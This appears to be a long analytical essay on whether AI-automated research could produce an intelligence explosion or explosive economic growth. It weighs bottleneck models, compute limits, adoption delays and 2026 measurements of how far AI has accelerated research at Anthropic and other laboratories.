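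The handoff falls in the second phase, and growth is super-exponential only while it moves from one steady rate to a faster one. The curve looks more like Hanson's history, with a new growth rate for each era, than like Roodman's. A hyperbola might fit the early part of the second phase well and still give a badly wrong forecast of what came next, because the growth rate stops climbing once the rounds can't get any shorter.

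The steady pace in the third phase is an assumption, and Ord allows for other patterns. In the last section's model with fixed compute, the percentage gain in each round stays the same only if λ and β are equal. It shrinks if β is larger. If λ is larger, it keeps rising, and growth remains super-exponential even with rounds of fixed length. The minimum generation time stops growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, but on its own it doesn't determine how fast growth will be afterwards or whether that pace will hold.

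### Where growth could level off

Ord lists several points where an intelligence explosion could stop before reaching the limits of intelligence itself. Discussions of the subject often assume it would stop only at those limits.

- Intelligence has limits of its own. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose an unfair game and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.
- Resources are limited too. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
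- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same compute.
- Training data contain little about some subjects, especially skills that people find hard to put into words.
- The AI system that starts the process may have weaknesses that it can't overcome.

Sandberg adds that the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, which would become harder to find as researchers used them up. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's arguments that an explosion is far from inevitable, one of which also involves a physical limit.

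None of this shows how high the ceiling is. It could be a little above the best human researchers or many powers of ten higher, and it could differ from one explosion to another. For example, if a laboratory's neural networks reached their limit, progress might stall until someone invented another kind of system. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that progress might flatten off even if AI could replace the full range of human research skills. He thinks an explosion is unlikely overall but credible.

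There might be little warning before growth levels off. In the standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K, the growth rate is k × (1 − A/K). When A is a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only a tenth below its initial value. If A doubled every month at first, it would climb from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it in a little over three months.

### How a score can become infinite

So far A has stood for capability or efficiency as if each had an agreed scale. Researchers can count how much compute a task needs, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. For example, chess programs' ratings have risen by similar amounts each year, so people often say the programs have improved at a roughly linear rate. But a rating is essentially a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent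 have grown exponentially.

The test for a singularity depends less on which measure a researcher chooses. If a quantity reaches infinity, its logarithm does so on the same date, so measuring either gives the same answer. The choice does matter when one measure has an upper limit and the other has none.

Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system runs, on average, before it fails. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, is a somewhat similar measure. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of ruining its work in any given hour, it will complete a 69-hour task half the time. If the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, its horizon rises to 693 hours. If the chance falls to zero, its horizon becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent.

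Such a system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly, lack originality or use far more compute than a better system. Ord compares the infinite time horizon to an infinity in the first mathematical description of a black hole, which appeared at the hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates. An infinite time horizon might likewise be possible, and even unremarkable. It would also do little to cause explosive progress, since a system that can work for longer without failing doesn't necessarily finish each round of research any sooner.

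Software efficiency could also rise without limit while AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of work. Even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce a system that excels where answers can't be checked automatically. Much recent progress has come from training on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

### How much the missing infinity matters

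Laboratories train several models at once and adopt better tools whenever they have them, rather than working in neat rounds. Ord accounts for this by modelling improvement as continuous but delayed, so that the speed of progress today depends on the AI systems of, say, three months ago. A fixed delay rules out a singularity just as fixed rounds do. Everything that determines the next three months of progress already exists when those months begin, so A can't reach infinity within them.

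The fastest loops are a more serious challenge. An AI system that rewrote its own supporting software every second could go through more than 30 million rounds in a year. Each round would still take at least a second, so there would be no singularity, but the growth would hardly differ from one. Ord answers that such loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better. A model that keeps redesigning the software around it will soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself improves, and that takes a slower loop. The fast loop would then add to the gain from each slow round without making the round much shorter. This argument rests on a judgement about today's systems, and it would largely not apply to a system that could keep improving its own model in seconds, without a long training run.

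Even where the argument holds, the extra time may be short. In the last section's fastest example, software efficiency initially grew at a rate of 1.1 a year, and that rate rose as A^0.25. The table compares that path with one where the gains take effect only every three months, about as long as it takes to train a new AI system.

| Software efficiency (starting from 1) | Years if improvement is continuous | Years if it comes in three-month rounds |
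|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 5¼ |
| infinite | 3.6 | never |

By the date when the continuous formula reaches infinity, software on the other path is only about 250 times as efficient as at the start, but it reaches a millionfold improvement less than two years later. A low ceiling on efficiency or fast-diminishing returns would prevent that, and the generation time affects neither.

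A much smaller change would matter too. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast but leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged. There would be no singularity, and growth that was exponential before would stay exponential, but each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. A laboratory that reached this speed a year before its nearest rival would gain nine extra years of progress, measured at the old rate, before the rival sped up too. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord worries about such leads because they could concentrate power and intensify the race between laboratories.

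Solomonoff tried to describe how a research community a hundred times as large might affect everyone else. He asked readers to suppose that relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear power, lasers and large computers, all products of the previous hundred years, had arrived in a single year. Any one of them, he wrote, might take a person years to understand.

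## What could hold growth back even if AI does the research?

Suppose a research project takes nine months of reading, coding and analysis, plus one month for an experiment. If AI did the reading, coding and analysis instantly, the project would take one month instead of ten, so the laboratory would work ten times as fast. Better AI could speed it up further only by shortening the experiment. If the experiment took half a month, the laboratory would work 20 times as fast as it did originally.

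Experiments are a weak link in research, because faster work on other steps cannot replace them. If the slow steps take up a share h of the original time, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h. If AI does half the work instantly, research can go at most twice as fast. The limit rises to ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

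In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy and argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times as productive.

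Even if each experiment takes a month, a laboratory with enough equipment could run a hundred at once and get a hundred results in that month instead of one. Slow experiments delay progress most when each one depends on the result of the last.

### What unlimited software would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of

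(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's income that now goes to those tasks. As in Tadepalli's model, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is low when one task can't easily replace another. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy. The two economists estimate that all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up about a third.

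| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of how easily machines replace workers find values between 0.3 and 0.7, but those studies also pick up firms handing new tasks to machines, so the elasticity between tasks in this model must be lower than the values they find. The history of computing also supports a low value. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. If firms could easily have substituted cheap computing for other things, they would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

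The 19 per cent figure is too low as a forecast, because the calculation treats the replaced workers as idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 per cent at the same elasticity. The calculation also leaves out any new technology the unlimited thinking might produce.

### How much past growth came from automation

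Jones and Tonetti spend most of their paper estimating how much of American growth since 1950 came from automation. This required the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical office records. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each industry, the tool listed tasks that have always been needed and that people could in principle do, such as tilling the soil on a farm, and then estimated how far machines had taken over each one.

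By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. In an average year, they took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and extra capital don't explain, grew by 1.2 per cent a year over the period. Jones and Tonetti divide this growth into two parts. General progress, which includes people getting better at their tasks, contributed at most −0.1 per cent a year. The other part came from machines improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital earned about 35 per cent of income, so this part contributed about 0.35 × 3.6, or 1.3 points.

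They then imagined that machines had improved just as fast but that firms had given them no new tasks after 1950. In that scenario, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 disappears. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become so cheap that further improvement hardly matters, and the slow improvement of human work limits overall growth. Growth continued because firms kept moving new tasks to machines.

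The 87 per cent depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent with 0.5, which would mean that without new automation productivity would have fallen. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead over people shrinks to 0.1 points a year and general progress explains nearly all productivity growth. The two economists call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

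If past growth came from moving tasks to machines, AI that moves them faster should raise growth. So even if the number is right, it isn't evidence for slow growth in particular.

### An explosion that takes forty years

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let better technology automate more tasks in both production and research, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to further automation. They set β at 3, in line with Bloom's figures, and run the model in two ways.

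If machines go on improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with no acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (In a later version, which Jones presented in mid-2026, the faster case reaches 13 per cent by 2040.)

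These outcomes follow from a condition similar to the one Aghion and colleagues derived. In the slower case, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually leads to a further improvement of about 0.95 per cent, just too little for growth to explode. In the faster case, it leads to a further improvement of about 2 per cent and growth explodes, but only after nearly 40 years, because machines take that long to replace the last weak links.

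In the model, even a small share of tasks left to people can also hold back growth. If people always have to do 5 per cent of tasks and machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises about 3.6-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. After that, it grows only as fast as people improve at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

They also assume that the labour force grows by 1 per cent a year for ever in both cases. This favours growth and is hard to reconcile with falling birth rates. In the slower case, if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually settles at 19 per cent a year. With a constant labour force, the same formula gives zero growth.

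*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between economists and AI companies to this disagreement about weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, argues that the elasticity matters only while the weak links are human labour. The blogger expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person around 2030, and argues that firms could then expand every task by building more machines, with growth possibly reaching at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

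Jones lists tasks that he expects people to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at any of these tasks that growth needs. The blogger's evidence is mostly the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks that AI can finish, and the weak point of the reply is its claim that this progress will carry over to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's data are also limited, since they end between 2017 and 2023 and mostly describe machines that could each do only one job.

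### Growth at the speed of compute

If AI and robots could do every job, the economy would still need computers to run them. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do all human work given enough compute. Physical work takes both compute and energy. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without it and "accessory" if it can. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottleneck work, and fine dining is probably accessory. As compute becomes abundant, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the accessory work, but it no longer holds growth back.

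Human work and compute then add to each other instead of multiplying. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. If the economy also has 100 units of compute, doubling the compute raises output by half, from 200 to 300. If it has 10,000 units, doubling the compute almost doubles output, from 10,100 to 20,100. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute.

Restrepo extends this to scientific research. Once AGI does all the bottleneck work in science, technology can keep advancing exponentially even as the population shrinks, but there is no singularity.

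Growth without a singularity could still be very fast. Restrepo uses estimates that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 per cent a year. If compute kept growing at that rate, output would eventually grow at the same rate. That is close to the 30 per cent a year that Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives as the usual definition of explosive growth.

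The result depends on how compute grows, which Restrepo assumes instead of explaining. The model therefore leaves out the feedback from AI to compute, since AI could design better chips or bring in the money to buy more of them. With that feedback, the growth rate of compute could rise. It could also fall, because a company can double its compute in a year today only while chips use a small share of the world's resources, and doubling gets harder as that share grows.

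Compute is also much scarcer than its recent growth suggests. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers can perform 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18, so the computers together would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. This is a poor guide to how many AI workers the world could run, because AI systems don't need to imitate a brain to do its work, but it shows why AGI would not immediately make labour unlimited.

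### Too few experiments

A shortage of compute could slow down AI research long before it limited the whole economy. A laboratory needs compute to run its AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train the next system. Suppose it has enough for 1,000 experiments a month, and its AI workforce grows from 1,000 researchers to 100,000. Each researcher then goes from one experiment a month to one about every eight years. The extra researchers can still think harder about which experiments to run, but they have to wait to test their ideas.

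An acceleration in software progress may not last. In the earlier laboratory example, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, progress sped up. If a shortage of experiments then cut λ to 0.4, below β, progress would slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes several shortages that could weaken the loop this way, including shortages of data and of human judgement about what to study.

How serious the shortage is depends on whether clever researchers can make up for missing compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote that paper, tried to estimate this in 2025 from data on leading AI companies, but their answer depends on the equation they use. In one version, researchers and compute replace each other easily, so fixed compute would not stop an acceleration. The other version accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. There, researchers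 can hardly substitute for compute, and a hundredfold increase in their number would achieve little.

The second version is more worrying if small experiments don't reliably predict the results of large ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, so a method that saves a lot of compute in a huge training run may save little in a small one. Part of what looks like software progress has therefore come from growth in compute, which is another reason to doubt estimates of λ and β based on years when compute grew rapidly.

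AI researchers might get round this problem by finding methods that work well at small scale, or by learning to predict the result of a large run from several small ones. They might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that the same chips could run more of them. A company whose AI earns more money can also buy more chips, although electricity, investors' money or the size of the economy may eventually limit how many.

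### AI that improves mainly at AI research

The same paper separates "narrow" capability, which AI needs to find better algorithms, from "broad" capability, which it needs for economically valuable work in general. An AI system might become superb at making training runs cheaper but improve much less at treating patients or managing a building site.

AI could improve much faster at AI research than at other work, because research gives it unusually quick and plentiful feedback. A researcher can often check a change to a training program within hours by measuring how much compute it saves, and AI can learn from thousands of such attempts. A builder takes years to find out whether a foundation was sound, and much of what an experienced nurse knows isn't recorded in any data. If broad capability depends on this kind of information, better algorithms alone won't raise it very much. AI research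 could then accelerate for years while medicine, construction and gross world product carried on much as before. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, even unlimited software adds only about 1 or 2 per cent to output.

(A further possibility is that AI gets better at some kinds of algorithmic work, such as speeding up existing methods, but not at others, such as inventing new ones. In that case the missing skills would slow down AI research too.)

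Bayesian Investor takes the opposite view, that learning transfers between tasks. He thinks AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when developers moved from systems built for one task to systems whose training on some tasks improves them at others. Faster AI research could also work on the missing skills directly, by designing robots that collect data or methods that learn from fewer examples. But someone would still have to deploy the robots, and the robots could collect data only as fast as physical tasks can be done.

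### Trials, permits and old habits

Medicine has weak links, such as patient trials, that intelligence can't remove directly. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. If AI designs it instantly, development still takes eight years, only a fifth less than before. AI could increase the number of successful drugs by more than it speeds up each one. If one candidate in ten used to pass its trials and AI raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Each trial would still need years to detect slow effects, so this kind of research would have a long minimum generation time, to use Ord's term.

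Regulators could also slow growth by forbidding AI systems to do work they do well, or by requiring a person to approve each decision. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for this by separating the point at which AI could do research as well and as cheaply as people from the point at which it actually replaces them. The paper concludes that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially, even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold.

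Firms have also been slow to adopt most earlier technologies, even when nobody stopped them. Electricity came into use in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and finished replacing it in the 1940s (Rinehart 2024, *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*). Tractors took 20 years to spread from America's wheat farms to its corn farms, and automatic exchanges took nearly a century to replace telephone operators.

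AI has similar cases. In a talk in May 2026, Jones pointed out that driverless cars were still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 contest for them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones says this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, so AI that helps with one part of the job makes the rest more valuable.

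Explosive growth does not require frictionless adoption, though Rinehart claims it does. A fixed delay in adoption would postpone an acceleration but need not prevent it, and in Jones and Tonetti's faster case growth explodes even though machines take decades to replace people. For a software loop, adoption matters most at a handful of AI companies, which have strong reasons to use their own products. Past adoption was slow partly because people had to learn to use each machine and rearrange their work around it. An AI system that could do an entire job would require less of this, and might do some of the rearranging itself. No such system has been around long enough to show whether firms would adopt it faster.

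The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that demand could also limit growth. A pizzeria that keeps getting more efficient eventually runs out of people who want more pizza, and knowing how to make pizza helps little with making hamburgers. Rich people also run short of time to enjoy what they buy. The essay predicts that AI will bring a temporary but possibly dramatic speed-up, well short of a sustained 30 per cent a year. This argument works better for consumer goods than for total output, because people can also spend money on the laboratories, power stations and chips that the research loop needs. It would apply more strongly if investors stopped funding these because they saw too few eventual customers.

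Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth over the next ten years are small. Jones and Tonetti's comparison includes Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and an estimate of 0.7 from Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices. Over a decade, the economy would end up less than 1 per cent larger on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 per cent larger on Aghion and Bunel's. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones that the effects will be modest for some time, even if AI keeps improving very rapidly.

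Weak links may not delay the harm that AI can do. Jones argues that they could even bring it forward, because breaking one link breaks the whole chain. A hacker could use an AI that is superhuman at programming to attack the financial system, even if the AI were no help in building a house.

### How fast would AI have to take over the remaining tasks?

In the network model described earlier, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

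The 1/h rule gives a rough idea of why. If people still do a tenth of research by time, research can run at most ten times as fast as before. If AI then takes over half the remaining human work every year, that limit grows exponentially, to 20, then 40, then 80. If each halving takes half as long as the one before, the limit reaches infinity at a finite date. But if the last 1 per cent of the work never passes to AI, research can never run more than a hundred times as fast as before. A hundredfold speed-up would still fit a century of research into a year, wherever the work doesn't depend on slow experiments.

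Everything therefore depends on how fast the human share shrinks, and estimates of that differ enormously.

| Source of the estimate | Work it covers | Time for machines to take over half the remaining human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, 1950–2023 | American private business | about 41 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, 1987–2017 | Making computers and electronics | about 17 years |
| Tadepalli, from METR's tests | AI research | about 100 days |

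These figures are compatible because they cover different work. To replace people across private business, machines have to dig, drive and look after children, while METR's tests consist of tasks that can be done on a computer. Jones and Tonetti's model also has automation speeding up from its historical pace. Tadepalli's figure depends on METR's choice of tasks and counts a task as done even if AI succeeds only half the time. Both figures could be about right, with AI research passing to machines within a few years and the wider economy following over several decades.

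Anyone who expects growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year for the next fifty years has to assume that AI will take over physical and social work at about the pace of earlier machines. They also have to assume that firms won't find ways to do without the tasks that are hard for AI. Washing machines, for example, clean clothes without copying what a person does at a washtub.

Explosive growth within ten years requires progress on computer tasks to carry over to robots, and every essential task to be automated before long. The supply of chips and electricity also has to grow quickly enough to run the new AI and robot workers, and governments have to allow it.

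The share of tasks that still need people, and how quickly it is falling, would indicate much earlier than growth figures whether the economy is heading for explosive growth or stagnation. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth looks the same on both paths for the next 75 years.

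## How much of the research has already passed to AI?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does, the simplest being the share of code it writes. AI wrote 50 per cent of new code at Google in early 2026, according to a figure from Google's parent company cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing, which Rai summarises in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

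The amount of code has grown too. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, they each contributed more than 45 times as much. Research has not sped up nearly as much. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) can write code that nobody would have paid a person to write, and someone still has to decide what to test and what the results mean.

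Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that the eightfold increase is still informative. He thinks that, on standard economic assumptions, it implies coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate depends heavily on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other research inputs. If research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles output. But if coding used to take only a third of a researcher's time, the last section's 1/h rule limits output to one and a half times its earlier level.

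Counting hours has similar problems. According to Anthropic's workforce report of October 2026, as described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents' working hours passed those of people in March 2026. By August, agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. But agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a step. If the hours include this waiting, six agent hours contain little more than one hour of work. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as the 1/h rule would predict.

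### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that covers research as well as code. Anthropic's own models rate the work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It at least collaborated on about 90 per cent. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026) defines collaborating as doing "large chunks of work under close human direction". Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

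The handoff is defined by AI's share of the work, and the index is a closer measure of that than a count of code. But AI's share can rise without people handing over any work. Suppose people still lead 100 projects, and Claude leads 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have started. If the index counts projects equally, Claude's share is 26 per cent, although people do as much as before. The index also doesn't measure how much the work contributed to better models.

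OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own figures, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in. The writer Ramez Naam read the company's results on real research tasks as flat, with no sign of explosive progress.

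These figures all come from the companies, and each company chose what to measure. Anthropic has urged other developers to report the same things using a public method, so that outsiders could compare laboratories.

### AI researchers on their own

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test in which they gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had written the papers rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the test measured whether specialists would accept the research, which the code figures do not.

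Companies' own tests also show mixed results. On some optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, recent models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them. The models mostly failed on complex debugging problems, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper also cites four attempts by Trehan and Chopra to have AI do research autonomously, in which the systems had trouble choosing good ideas and carrying them out.

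AI is getting better at judgement, though. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of its own researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. AI has improved much more at repeating known work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark for reproducing published results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

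Testing AI on separate tasks can miss the difficulty of a whole project, where nobody has defined the problem in advance and checking the answer may take months. It can also miss what AI adds when it works with people, which is how laboratories mostly use it.

### How much faster Anthropic has become

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026. They examined internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

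The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on which models are included. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and then about 1.7 times with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. When it included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

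METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but calls that number very uncertain.

These estimates give a rough idea of how much of Anthropic's progress depends on AI. Taking the old pace as 1 and the new pace as 2, if AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, or 40 per cent slower than now. Progress would slow by about 18 per cent if the new pace is 1.3, METR's low figure, and by about 53 per cent if it is 3, METR's high figure. The true loss would be somewhat larger, because the old pace already included some help from AI. Without the people, nearly all progress would stop, since METR found that AI mainly assists with the research rather than doing it fully autonomously.

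Measured by its effect on results, AI probably hasn't taken over most of the research, even at Anthropic, but it is much more than a minor aid.

The same arithmetic helps reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. On METR's figures, AI raises the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7, so the total pace can be twice the old one even if AI's effect is less than twofold. The difference was small in any case. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the August document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

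There are reasons to be careful with the doubling. The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at others. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. And progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025.

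Outsiders can't weigh most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and promised an analysis from Anthropic within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

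Anthropic's staff give much higher figures than either organisation. In informal polls in October, those using the newest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and METR's own research on how badly people judge such effects.

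### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Anthropic's staff and compute kept growing while its progress sped up. A doubled pace therefore doesn't show that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without that growth, which is the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists estimated the strength of the loop directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in September 2026. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

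return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, combines 37 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Opus 4.7, and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

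- The return to research is the ratio g/n from the discussion of Eth and Davidson: the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Research effort here includes experiments and AI labour as well as staff. The economists assume that both efficiency and effort have tripled each year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.
- The effect of capability on research effort is the proportional increase in effort that a laboratory gets from one more point on the index. The economists have almost no direct evidence for it.
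- The effect of software efficiency on capability is about 6.5. In past models, multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, went with a gain of about 6.5 points. The economists assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more compute.

The condition is therefore 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, where x is the unknown effect of one point on research effort. It holds if x is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point has to add more than about 15 per cent to research effort.

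To see why, suppose software becomes 1 per cent more efficient, which raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15.4 per cent to research effort, effort rises by 1 per cent, which eventually makes the software another 1 per cent more efficient. Each improvement leads to another of the same size. If each point adds only 9 per cent, the next improvement is about 0.6 per cent and the one after about 0.3 per cent, so the effect fades.

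The 9 per cent comes from a survey. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. The economists compare this with early 2025, when studies had not shown clearly that AI helped engineers at all, and spread the increase over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8:

ln 4 / 16 = 1.39 / 16 ≈ 0.09

Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required staff to become nearly 12 times as productive. (The calculation also mixes two models. The survey was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so it works only if the two are about equally capable.)

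Even 9 per cent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR's own survey of technical workers gave a figure of between 1.4 and 2 times. Staff are also only one input to research, alongside compute for experiments. An estimate that the economists cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same weight in research effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. That increase works out to about 3 per cent per point, a fifth of the threshold.

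However, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been rising. The economists note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the first 10 of the 16 points had added nothing to productivity and the last 6 had produced the whole fourfold increase, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the recent effect would be 23 per cent per point, well above the threshold.

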